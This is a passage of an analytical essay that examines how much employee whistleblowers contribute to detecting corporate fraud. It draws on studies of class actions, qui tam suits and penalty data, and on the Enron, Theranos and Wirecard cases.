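Someone who acts late can still be indispensable. Suppose a short seller publishes doubts about a company's sales, the company denies everything, and investors lose interest. A year later, an accountant at the company gives prosecutors the forged invoices. A researcher who credits whoever acted first would credit the short seller, even though the case would have failed without the accountant.

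Researchers can rarely prove that a fraud would have stayed hidden without the insider, but the timing of the report offers a clue. Most of what an employee reveals a month before a bankruptcy would probably have come out anyway, while the same report five years earlier could save investors a lot of money.

An insider's effect on the outcome is easier to study because penalties and prison terms are usually public. The SEC also has to judge this effect when it sets the size of a whistleblower's award. In one order, the SEC credited a claimant with enabling it to move quickly and recover nearly all of the investors' money before the defendants could squander it. (The SEC keeps claimants' identities secret, so this one may not have been an employee.)

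### Enron

Jonathan Weil, a reporter in Dallas, wrote a stock column for the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. In July 2000, an acquaintance in the investment business phoned him and suggested that he look at where Enron's profits came from. Weil's article, published that September, pointed out that Enron and other energy traders were reporting profits based on their own estimates of what long-term contracts would earn, and that they had not yet received much of those profits in cash.

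*Fortune* published its own doubts about Enron in early 2001. The company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, objected that the magazine's source stood to profit if Enron's share price fell, according to a *New York Times* report that Dyck and colleagues quote.

Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, about its accounts in August 2001. She didn't go to the SEC or the press, and the public learned of her memo only in January 2002, after Enron had filed for bankruptcy.

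A different insider had already helped reporters by then. In late August 2001, Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller mentioned in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Enron's chief financial officer was running partnerships that didn't appear on the company's balance sheet. *Reporters Follow the Enron Money in High-Stakes Whodunit*, an excerpt from their book, recounts that an inside source then phoned and provided critical information and documents. In October, Enron announced a large loss and the SEC opened an inquiry.

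Dyck and colleagues credit whoever acted first, and Weil's article on Enron came 11 months before Watkins's memo. The article also named no other source, which they require before crediting a journalist. If they credited the person who tipped off the journalist instead, the credit would go to the investor who phoned Weil, not to Watkins.

The fraud would probably have collapsed even without Watkins or the reporters' inside source, because some of the partnerships relied on Enron's own shares to cover their losses, and the share price was already falling in 2001. But insiders did affect the court cases. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, pleaded guilty and testified against Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. An accomplice who talks after being charged doesn't count as having detected the fraud, but he may be more useful to prosecutors than an honest employee who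 saw only part of the scheme.

The official watchdogs have the weakest claim to credit. In the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case*, Senator Joe Lieberman said that virtually no one in the system meant to protect investors had seen the disaster coming.

### Theranos and Wirecard

The class-action study could not have included Theranos or Wirecard. Both frauds came to light after 2004, Theranos never listed its shares, and Wirecard was a German company.

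Theranos claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014, Tyler Shultz, a young employee, complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and wrote under a false name to New York State's health department about how the company checked its tests' accuracy. Neither had much effect. In early 2015, a pathologist who wrote a blog shared his suspicions with John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou then found former employees willing to talk, including Shultz. His article that October reported that Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of its tests.

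A month earlier, Erika Cheung, who had worked in the Theranos laboratory, had written to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived soon afterwards and found serious problems. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022, after hearing testimony from Cheung and a former laboratory director.

Dyck and colleagues' rule would probably credit employees with this case, because Carreyrou's article cited former employees as sources. If he had left them out, the same rule would have credited the newspaper. Shultz complained to the state before any journalist acted, but his complaint achieved little.

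Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts since 2015, after a hedge fund manager pointed him to the company. In 2016, short sellers published a report accusing Wirecard of money laundering. The company still joined Germany's main share index in 2018.

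In 2018, finance staff in Singapore told Pav Gill, a lawyer at Wirecard, about suspected forged contracts. Gill started an internal investigation. The company forced him out, and he took documents that later reached the *Financial Times*. The newspaper reported the allegations in January 2019. The German regulator, BaFin, responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In 2020, a special audit by KPMG could not confirm much of the reported business, and the regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts.

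In the Wirecard case, who gets the credit depends on which event the researcher treats as the start. The journalist has the best claim for 2015, the short sellers for 2016 and the employees for 2018. If short selling had risen sharply just before the chosen date, the rule for hidden short sellers could also shift the credit to them.

| Case | Employee's claim | Journalist's claim | Investor's or short seller's claim | Regulator's claim |
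|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | An inside source supplied documents in 2001 | Weil questioned the profits in 2000 | An investor suggested the story to Weil | The SEC opened an inquiry after the press reports |
| Theranos | Shultz complained to a state agency in 2014 | Carreyrou made the problems public in 2015 | None, as there were no listed shares to sell short | Federal inspectors confirmed problems in the laboratory |
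| Wirecard | Gill and colleagues uncovered suspected forgeries in 2018 | McCrum questioned the accounts from 2015 | Short sellers published a report in 2016 | Very weak, as BaFin acted against the critics |

Insiders supplied important evidence in all three cases. But these frauds are famous partly because of their insiders, so they don't show how often insiders supply such evidence in ordinary cases.

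### Tips that the class-action study could not see

Dyck and colleagues admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited, which would make employees look less important than they were. The problem is greatest when the credit goes to journalists. If an article cites "a former employee", the study credits employees, but if it prints the same facts without a source, the study credits the media. A reporter who wants to protect a nervous source has good reason to leave the source out.

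Employees lose the credit when the records don't mention them at all, but not simply because they are anonymous. In 10 of the study's 27 accounts of employee whistleblowing, the records don't name the whistleblower but do show that an employee was involved.

Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, gave information about the company to a short seller, a lawyer for investors, a newspaper and the government. Dyck and colleagues credit him with exposing the fraud, but they might have credited one of the people he told if the *Wall Street Journal* had not later described his efforts.

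Schepis (2025), in *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster*, criticizes the SEC for failing to reward whistleblowers who went to the media first. If the SEC opens a case after reading an article, the employee who tipped off the reporter may therefore receive no reward and not be counted in statistics on who uncovers fraud.

The study's own counts limit how much hidden tips could change the result.

| Assumption | Calculation | Employees' share |
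|---|---|---|
| The study's count, externally detected frauds only | 26 ÷ 152 | 17% |
| An employee's tip lay behind every media, industry-regulator and SEC case | (26 + 20 + 20 + 10) ÷ 152 | 50% |
| The study's count, all frauds | 26 ÷ 216 | 12% |
| An employee's internal report lay behind every case that management or the board revealed | (26 + 64) ÷ 216 | 42% |
| Both kinds of hidden report lay behind all of these cases | (26 + 50 + 64) ÷ 216 | 65% |

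The 50, 42 and 65 percent are ceilings under these assumptions, not estimates. (The 42 percent is close to the ACFE survey's 43 percent for tips only by coincidence.)

Employee tips were probably behind well under half of the externally detected frauds. Weil's first lead on Enron came from an investor, and the columnist Herb Greenberg found one company's secret in an equipment advertisement, without an insider's help. Regulators also find some problems during their own inspections.

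A narrower calculation reassigns to employees only the cases without the study's "smoking gun" label. The label applies to 13 of the 20 media cases, 17 of the 20 industry-regulator cases and 8 of the 10 SEC cases, which leaves 12 without it. If employees had secretly started those 12, their share would be 38 of 152, or 25 percent. This isn't a firm upper limit either, because even when a journalist discovers a fraud directly, an employee may have suggested where to look.

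Employees may also have tipped off analysts, short sellers or law firms, as Beatty tried to do. None of the ceilings allows for this.

For the frauds that management or the board revealed, the ceiling already excludes some known whistleblowers. If the records showed that a company confessed because a whistleblower was about to expose it, Dyck and colleagues credited the whistleblower. But internal reports usually leave no public trace, so an uncredited employee is more plausible here than in the media cases, especially as many of these confessions followed a change of management.

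### Do insiders change the outcome?

Call and colleagues examined whether cases with a whistleblower end in heavier punishment. They studied enforcement actions that the SEC and the US Justice Department have brought over misleading financial statements since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Their data on whistleblowers came mainly from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles complaints from employees who say their employer punished them for reporting financial misconduct. Through a freedom of information request, they obtained 934 of these complaints, filed between 2002 and 2010. OSHA must pass the complaints to the SEC.

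According to the magazine CFO, 22.5 percent of the 658 enforcement actions, or 148, involved a whistleblower. But ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that only 13 of the 148 filed their complaint before the earliest known investigation. By this measure, an employee acted first in 2 percent of all the actions and became involved later in about 21 percent.

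The 2 percent may be too low. Employees turn to OSHA after their employer has retaliated, so they could have reported the fraud internally months before the recorded date. The 22.5 percent may be too high as a measure of influence, because the researchers couldn't see whether the SEC or the Justice Department used what each whistleblower said.

An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), found whistleblowers in a much lower share of actions, 145 of 1,133 (13 percent) between 1978 and 2012. The number of whistleblower cases is almost the same as in the later version, but the draft also counts actions from the decades before OSHA collected these complaints, when whistleblowers were less likely to appear in the records.

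In the published study, whistleblower involvement goes with much heavier penalties.

| Predicted outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's penalty ($ million) | 8.7 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Employees' penalties ($ million) | 22.8 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Prison sentence (months) | 22.5 | 41.9 | 1.9 |

These figures are predictions from a statistical model, and those for companies and prison terms cover only cases where the authorities imposed such a penalty. The researchers advise caution because a few very large penalties can distort the averages. When a whistleblower is involved, the company is also 8.5 percent more likely to face a financial penalty, and criminal sanctions against its employees are 6.6 percent more likely.

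The difference in company penalties was $77 million in the draft and about $22 million in the published version. The estimate seems to depend heavily on how the researchers handled the largest penalties. The change of period probably doesn't explain the lower figure, since the draft's results were similar for cases under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Cause or selection?

Whistleblowers could increase penalties by telling investigators which documents to request and whom to question, although regulators can demand documents and interview staff without a whistleblower. Employees may also be more willing to complain about the most blatant frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway.

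Call and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing cases of similar seriousness. The difference in penalties remained after they accounted for factors including how hard the violation was to detect, how widespread it was within the company, how much the company cooperated, and the company's size and industry.

Based on the totals in the draft, penalties averaged about $208 million in actions with a whistleblower and $50 million in the others, a gap of $158 million. Adjusting for measured differences between cases reduced the gap to $116 million, so those differences explain only about a quarter of the original gap. Call and colleagues multiplied the remaining gap by the 145 cases with a whistleblower and concluded that whistleblowers had enabled regulators to obtain $16.86 billion more than they otherwise would have. That conclusion holds only if nothing else explains the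 remaining gap.

The draft also reweighted the cases to make those with and without whistleblowers more alike, and attributed 27.5 percent of all penalties to whistleblowers. Reweighting can balance only what researchers have measured, and the strength of the evidence in a case is hard to measure. If a company's emails contain an open order to falsify the accounts, for example, its employees may be more likely to complain and its executives more likely to go to prison.

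The timing of the complaints raises another problem. The draft counted a whistleblower if the complaint came at any time between the start of the violation and the end of the proceedings, so longer cases had more time to acquire one. Suppose that an employee has a 3 percent chance of complaining in each year of a case and that complaints have no effect on it. The probability of at least one complaint in a case that lasts n years is

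P = 1 − 0.97^n,

which gives 11 percent for a four-year case and 22 percent for an eight-year one. Whistleblowers would then appear to make cases longer even though they did nothing.

This may explain part of the draft's finding that actions with whistleblowers lasted about 10 months longer. The published study separates whistleblowers by when they came forward. According to CFO, the authorities tended to discover violations sooner when whistleblowers came forward before the investigation, and proceedings tended to take longer when they came forward during it. The first result fits the idea that early tips help, although it depends on only 13 cases. The second could mean that whistleblowers give investigators more to examine, or that longer investigations attract more complaints.

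The evidence supports a link between insiders and heavier penalties, but it is unclear how much insiders increase them. I would be wary of attributing the full threefold difference in fines to whistleblowers, especially since nine out of ten of them joined a case that was already under way.

The study also doesn't cover complaints that led to no enforcement action, and there seem to be many of these. Even if all 148 whistleblower cases had come from the 934 OSHA allegations, with one allegation per case, about five in six allegations would have had no matching enforcement action. Some of those employees were probably mistaken, and others may have been right about a fraud that regulators never pursued.

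## Do rewards and legal protection raise the employees' share?

In the class-action frauds, 82 percent of the named employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under duress or lost important responsibilities. Rewards probably persuade more employees to take that risk, but the most direct test of their effect on employees' share of detected frauds depends on seven cases. The best evidence that legal protection helps comes from workplace safety, and it doesn't show whether protected employees would expose a larger share of corporate frauds.

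### What whistleblowers lose

The 82 percent is 14 of 17 cases, and Dyck and colleagues relied on what the whistleblowers alleged. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 59 to 94 percent. Donald McLendon, the executive who blew the whistle in the Columbia/HCA and Olsten cases, is counted more than once. Counting each whistleblower once, and treating two men at the funeral company Service Corporation International as one, gives 12 of 15, or 80 percent.

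The 14 cases cover very different losses. They include Carl Vogel, the chief executive who resigned from ICG, although another company made him its chief executive within a year. They also include Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, who received a 27-month sentence and had to pay $6.9 million, which looks more like punishment for his own part in the fraud than retaliation. William Kerley, the finance chief of JDN Realty, isn't among the 14, even though he claimed to have lost $19 million, including legal costs and the cost of losing his job.

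Some of the other whistleblowers suffered for years. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lived in five towns over the next ten years. George Galatis, the engineer at Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again.

Many employees try to avoid these consequences by staying anonymous. The 2009 manuscript puts the share of employee whistleblowers who hid their identity at 45 percent in its introduction and 37 percent in a later passage. The list of cases supports the lower figure, because 10 of its 27 entries have no named whistleblower. Some of these ten may not have been hiding, since they include union members at Union Pacific and maintenance workers at America West who acted as groups.

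Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger group of people, who filed qui tam suits between 1994 and 2012. Among them were 897 employees who said they had raised the problem inside the company before suing. By their account, companies fired 37 percent of them, harassed 16 percent, threatened 10 percent and demoted 6 percent. Another 7 percent quit, and about 20 percent experienced no retaliation.

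At most 50 percent of these whistleblowers were fired, quit or were demoted, well below the 82 percent in the class actions. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary whistleblower can expect. The class actions were large public scandals, and newspapers may be more likely to name a whistleblower whose career was ruined than one who kept the same job.

Dey and colleagues also traced the later careers of 89 whistleblowers from listed companies, using their profiles on a professional networking site. On average, the whistleblowers spent 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was better in 31 percent of cases, equivalent in 21 percent and worse in 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep such a profile, so actual outcomes could be worse.

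For a less selective comparison, the researchers used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500, or 7 to 9 percent, lower than their colleagues'. This estimate is indirect because the researchers used the median income of each person's neighborhood, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss.

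Both studies could include only employees who spoke up. Those who expected worse treatment probably kept quiet, so the losses of known whistleblowers may be smaller than those the others would have faced.

### What they can gain

The largest rewards in the class-action study came from three settled qui tam cases, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million. But the list of cases names McLendon as the whistleblower for both $35 million payments, so the average covers only two people. The rewards took five to ten years to arrive. Mark Parker, the branch manager at Apria, also filed a qui tam suit, but the government didn't join it and the list shows no reward.

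Dey and colleagues put the expected reward for an ordinary qui tam whistleblower far lower. They multiplied the share of lawsuits that settle, the average settlement and the whistleblower's usual part of it:

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 = about $140,000.

The expected reward would cover a year without pay at the median US employee's salary of about $50,600, plus almost 14 years of earning $6,500 less. But few whistleblowers receive close to this average amount, because more than 80 percent of the lawsuits in the calculation don't settle. The calculation also doesn't subtract the lawyer's share. The estimate depends heavily on which lawsuits are included. In a subset of employees' suits, the average settlement was about $15 million, which would make the expected reward several times larger.

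Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, describes an employee's decision with a model that includes the chance of winning, the amount recovered and the cost of suing. In simplified form, suing pays on average if

s × π × R > C,

where s is the whistleblower's share, π the probability of success, R the amount recovered and C the cost. Suppose that s is 20 percent, π is 18.5 percent, and C is a year's pay plus ten years of earning $6,500 less, or about $115,600. R must then be more than $3.1 million. For a fraud that could bring in $100 million, the expected reward is $3.7 million.

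Such rewards therefore give employees a strong reason to report a large fraud but little reason to report a small one. If the rewards work, they should raise employees' value-weighted share more than their share of cases.

Employees also have motives other than money. Dyck and colleagues found that a wish to avoid legal liability seemed relevant in 35 percent of the cases with a named whistleblower. In 29 percent, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal. It is unclear how often the company fired these employees for speaking up and how often they spoke up because they had already been fired. A law against retaliation comes too late to influence the decision of those who had already been fired.

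### More money in healthcare, more employee whistleblowers

Qui tam rewards are much more likely in US healthcare than in most other industries, because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues used this difference to test whether rewards lead employees to report fraud.

| | Healthcare | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Externally detected frauds | 17 | 135 |
| Exposed by employees | 7 | 19 |
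| Employees' share (%) | 41 | 14 |
| 95 percent confidence interval (%) | 22–64 | 9–21 |

The gap of 27 percentage points is large, but its exact size is very uncertain. If the industry made no difference, the chance of employees exposing seven or more of the 17 healthcare frauds would be about 1 in 90. McLendon accounts for two of the seven, so it is fairer to count him once, which raises the chance to about 1 in 35. That is still reasonable evidence of a real difference.

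Employees in healthcare might speak up more for reasons other than money. People in regulated industries may be more sensitive to wrongdoing, so Dyck and colleagues adjusted for whether an industry was regulated. Healthcare companies may also have fewer layers of management, which would make it easier for staff to see what executives are doing, so the researchers adjusted for the typical number of layers in each industry.

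| Adjusted for | Estimated effect of healthcare (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Regulation | 30 |
| Layers of management | 31 |
| Both | 37 |

Employees exposed fewer frauds in industries with more layers, but adjusting for this made the effect of healthcare larger. But these controls are crude. The measure of regulation groups hospitals with banks, airlines and telephone companies. It doesn't account for doctors, nurses and billing clerks all seeing whether a patient received the treatment on the bill, or for the professional duties many of them have to patients.

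The individual cases give some support to the explanation based on money. Seven companies on the study's list of employee cases appear to be in healthcare. The list shows a qui tam suit for four of them (Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten and Quorum) but not for the other three (HealthSouth, PhyCor and Tenet). If employees had exposed the 17 healthcare frauds at the same rate as other frauds, they would have exposed two or three of them instead of seven. The difference of four or five cases is close to the number of qui tam suits.

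But a suit doesn't prove that the reward was decisive, since someone who would have reported the fraud anyway still has good reason to claim the money. Two of the other three healthcare cases suggest different motives. Smith seems to have wanted to limit his legal liability at HealthSouth, and the doctors at PhyCor wanted better working conditions. The list gives no motive for the unnamed employee at Tenet.

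The comparison may also understate the effect of rewards because the study counts defense among the other industries. Defense contractors sell to the government too, so their employees can file qui tam suits.

#### Did rewards bring more baseless suits?

Critics of rewards worry that they encourage employees to make false accusations. Dyck and colleagues counted a securities class action as frivolous if it was dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. By that definition, 37 percent of the original suits in healthcare were frivolous, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. They conclude that rewards don't lead to more frivolous suits.

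The 37 percent given for frivolous healthcare suits doesn't match the table's counts of 17 frauds and 13 frivolous suits, since 13 of 30 is 43 percent. Most likely, there were 19 frauds and 11 frivolous suits, which would give 37 percent, and the table mistakenly leaves out two frauds that the companies revealed themselves. If 43 percent is correct, the gap between healthcare and other industries could easily be due to chance.

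A more basic problem is that investors' lawyers, not employees, bring these shareholder suits, so a low rate of frivolous ones doesn't show that employees made few false accusations. The test would miss any baseless qui tam suit that didn't lead to a class action.

### Protection without a reward

Dyck and colleagues also compared frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with those that ended afterwards, up to 2004. The Act protected employees who reported fraud but didn't pay them for doing so.

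| Detector | Cases before | Cases after | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Share by value before (%) | Share by value after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 21 | 5 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Auditors | 7 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 18 |
| SEC | 6 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| All others | 80 | 20 | 70 | 53 | 74 | 52 |
| Total | 114 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent after the law, which Dyck and colleagues take as a sign that protection didn't make employees more willing to come forward. But much of the fall occurred because auditors exposed a larger share of the frauds, which lowered everyone else's share. Without the auditors' cases, employees exposed 21 of 107 frauds (19.6 percent) before the law and 5 of 29 (17.2 percent) afterwards.

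Chance could explain the rest. If employees had kept exposing 18 percent of the frauds, there would have been about a one in four chance of their exposing five or fewer of the next 38. The confidence interval for their share in the later period runs from about 6 to 27 percent, so protection could have raised that share by half without the increase showing up clearly in these data.

By value, the employees' share rose from 15.2 to 23.5 percent. This rise is no better evidence that protection worked, because the later figure comes from five cases and one or two large settlements can change it substantially.

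Even with more cases, it would be hard to isolate the effect of legal protection. Within the same few years, Arthur Andersen collapsed, auditors received new duties and more independence from management, the SEC's budget grew, and analysts came under new rules. Many of the frauds that ended in 2003 had probably started before the law existed.

The law may also have changed who gets credit for uncovering fraud. If an employee used the confidential channel the law required and the company then disclosed the fraud, the case would probably count as the company's own disclosure and drop out of this table. Better protection could therefore have led more employees to report fraud while lowering their measured share.

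However, job protection alone probably has a limited effect. Dyck and colleagues point out that a protected employee can still face hostile coworkers and miss promotions. Protection also doesn't help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

### What happens when losing a job costs less

A stronger test needs a change in how much employees lose through retaliation, and that change can't coincide with a wave of other reforms. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the financial harm to a whistleblower who is fired, although they don't stop a company from firing one.

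After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. That pattern fits the idea that fear of dismissal had kept employees quiet.

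Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would increase by 36.9 percent if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. According to its abstract, the higher benefits did not cause more misconduct.

With such an increase, employees would have exposed about 36 frauds in the class actions instead of 26. Their share would have risen from 17 percent to roughly 22 percent (36 of 162) if the ten additional frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden, or 24 percent (36 of 152) if another detector would otherwise have exposed them.

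That calculation is optimistic, since no law prevents every dismissal. It also depends on fraud being like a safety problem, such as a missing guard on a machine, which a worker can see and has a personal interest in getting fixed. An accountant who suspects that sales are fake may need months to be sure and gains nothing directly from stopping the fraud.

Evidence on legal protection also comes from workplace safety. Most US employers can normally dismiss workers without giving a reason, but some states adopted an exception that forbids firing them for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted the exception. They estimate that it explains 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and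 1994.

The exception protected workers who claimed compensation as well as those who complained, so the result can't be credited to whistleblowing alone. But it suggests that legal protection can change how companies behave. If employers made workplaces safer because workers could do either without losing their jobs, the law may have worked partly by reducing the number of problems to report.

### When courts raise the payout

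Dey and colleagues have the best evidence on whether larger rewards bring more reports. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits from all 94 US district courts, which belong to 12 regional circuits. An appeals court's ruling binds only the district courts in its circuit, so it can raise the possible reward in one part of the country but not elsewhere.

They used three such rulings:

- In 1994, the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's influence over settlements in cases that it had not joined. A whistleblower could then offer a company a broader release from liability in return for a larger settlement.
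- In 2002, the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint.
- In 2007, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damage to the government.

The researchers compared the change in each affected court with the change in other courts over the same period. They also adjusted for general time trends and lasting differences between courts.

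| Outcome | Change after a ruling that raised rewards |
|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | +6.9% |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | +36.5% |
| Suits that the department joined | +3.2 percentage points |
| Suits that settled | +3.0 percentage points |
| Employees' suits first reported inside the company | No clear change |

Lawsuits increased, but only slightly. The average district court received fewer than three qui tam suits a year, so a 6.9 percent rise means about one more suit per court every four or five years. The number filed in unaffected courts didn't fall, so whistleblowers don't seem to have moved cases from one court to another.

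A small effect is plausible, since the rulings only increased rewards that were already large. Creating a reward where none existed could have a much bigger effect. Employees may also know too little about rewards to react to a change in them. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programs, doubt that regulators will investigate, or fear retaliation.

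Dey and colleagues argue that the additional suits contained valuable information, because the Justice Department would otherwise have dropped them quickly instead of investigating them for longer. The higher settlement rate supports this view, but the 1994 ruling also gave whistleblowers and companies a new reason to settle by changing the rules for settlements. The researchers say the ruling may also have led the department to join more cases so that it could prevent deals at the government's expense. The rates at which cases were settled and at which the department joined them could therefore both have risen without any improvement in the quality of the suits.

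Still, the results don't support the fear that higher rewards mainly attract baseless claims or lead employees to bypass their employers. More than half of the employees who sued had told the company first, and larger rewards didn't clearly change that proportion. Those who had told the company said it ignored the problem in 60 percent of cases and investigated it in only 6 percent.

These findings measure the number of lawsuits, not the share of frauds that employees exposed. About 70 percent of the whistleblowers in the court documents were employees, and the rest included customers, contractors and competitors. If rewards encourage all these groups equally, the number of exposed frauds can rise while the employees' share of qui tam cases stays about the same.

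### What the official figures show

According to Justice Department figures cited by Dey and colleagues, whistleblowers filed 12,643 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1987 and 2018, or 71 percent of the total, and the government started the rest. If employees filed 70 percent of the whistleblowers' suits, they accounted for about half of all suits under the act.

The 50 percent figure is far above the 17 percent in the class actions, but the two aren't comparable. The 50 percent is based on accusations, and fewer than 30 percent of the whistleblowers' suits that Dey and colleagues studied had settled. It also depends on a law that requires a private person to file a suit to claim the reward. If a hospital employee phones a government investigator instead, the resulting case could be counted as the government's own.

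Recoveries are a better measure of the cases' value. Leder-Luis reports that whistleblowers' suits brought the government $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2018 and the whistleblowers received $301 million. The record $6.8 billion for fiscal year 2025 isn't directly comparable because it covers all False Claims Act cases, including those the government started.

The SEC's program matters more for fraud against investors, but counts of tips and awards don't show what share of cases come from whistleblowers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a law firm's review, says that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar markets, reported record whistleblower numbers for 2024. More tips could mean that employees expose a larger share of frauds, that more people know about the reward, or that more people send in weak complaints. Calculating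 the whistleblowers' share would require the agencies to publish both their total number of enforcement cases and how many began with a tip.

Rewards have also spread to other kinds of misconduct. Cleary Gottlieb lists a three-year Justice Department trial program for reports of certain corporate crimes, as well as work on reward programs for financial crime and vehicle safety. Dyck and colleagues recommended extending qui tam rewards to corporate fraud in general. The SEC's program, which began too late to appear in their data, partly does this.

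### Why a successful reward may leave the share unchanged

Rewards can reduce fraud as well as expose it. Leder-Luis studied this effect in Medicare, using four groups of successful cases that included dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of defendants in total. The study compared spending on each type of treatment that whistleblowers had identified as fraudulent with a combined measure of spending on similar treatments. The two had followed the same path before the lawsuits, so the gap that opened afterwards is an estimate of how much the lawsuits changed spending.

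The lawsuits led to settlements of $1.9 billion. Over the five years after whistleblowers filed them, Medicare spent an estimated $18.9 billion less on the disputed treatments, after allowing for higher spending on substitutes. That is about ten times the settlements. Leder-Luis also gives an average ratio of 6.8 across the four groups, which differs from the overall ratio because the groups' ratios varied widely.

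Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018, or about five cents for each dollar that whistleblowers recovered that year.

Other rewarded cases may achieve less, since these were among the largest successful ones. Some of the lower spending could reflect doctors giving up legitimate treatments to avoid trouble, though Leder-Luis looked for harm to patients in one of the case studies and found none. The estimates also don't show what would have happened without the False Claims Act, because the government might have found some of these frauds itself. But they leave out other types of fraud that companies may have abandoned after seeing the lawsuits.

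A reward can deter fraud, and this can hide its success by lowering the employees' share of detected cases. Executives who fear that their staff will report them are most likely to give up the frauds that staff can easily see, which are also the ones that employees most often expose. The share would be unaffected if deterrence reduced every kind of fraud by the same proportion.

Suppose there are 100 frauds that employees can easily see and 200 that they can't. Employees expose 20 percent of the first kind and none of the second, while other detectors expose 20 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second. A new reward then raises the employees' rate for the first kind from 20 to 30 percent, and companies respond by committing only 60 frauds of that kind instead of 100.

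| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that staff can easily see | 100 | 60 |
| Other frauds | 200 | 200 |
| Exposed by employees | 20 | 18 |
| Exposed by others | 80 | 72 |
| Employees' share of detected frauds (%) | 20 | 20 |
| Frauds never found | 200 | 170 |

The reward has made employees 50 percent more likely to expose a fraud they can see, and it has prevented 40 frauds. But employees expose two fewer cases than before, and their share is still exactly 20 percent.

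The employees' share can also stay the same without any deterrence if other detectors improve at the same time. If a reward raises the number of frauds that employees expose from 20 to 30, while stricter audits and a larger SEC budget raise everyone else's total from 80 to 120, employees still account for one case in five. Something like this may have happened after 2002, when auditors began to expose many more frauds.

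## What do the shares say about fraud that is never found?

A detection share covers only frauds that somebody found. By the best available estimate, about two thirds of frauds at large US companies stay hidden. If that is right, a group that made 17 percent of the detections caught fewer than 6 percent of all frauds, and its share doesn't measure how well it finds fraud.

### Frauds missing from the records

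The US government does not try to measure corporate crime, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, so there is no official total to compare the detected cases with.

A whole type of fraud can escape notice for years, as the backdating of stock options did until about 2005. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that 12 percent of listed companies between 1996 and 2005 had a chief executive who received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. Some of these grants may have fallen on that day by chance.

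Other frauds are discovered only inside the company. If the company corrects its figures before publishing them, investors have nothing to sue over. Soltes (2019), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, examined confidential records from several large multinationals and found, on average, more than two internally confirmed cases of financial misconduct per company per week. Public data would suggest about one case per company every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. Two cases a week would add up to about 450 over that time.

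That comparison probably overstates the amount of hidden corporate fraud, because many of the internal cases may be offenses by individual staff against the company. But if employees reported many of these cases, they stopped misconduct that studies of public cases don't include.

### How Andersen's collapse exposed hidden frauds

When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients' new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own boards were also looking for similar frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues used this sudden scrutiny to estimate the detection likelihood, the probability that somebody will find an existing fraud.

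The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny that followed could not have stopped companies from starting these frauds.

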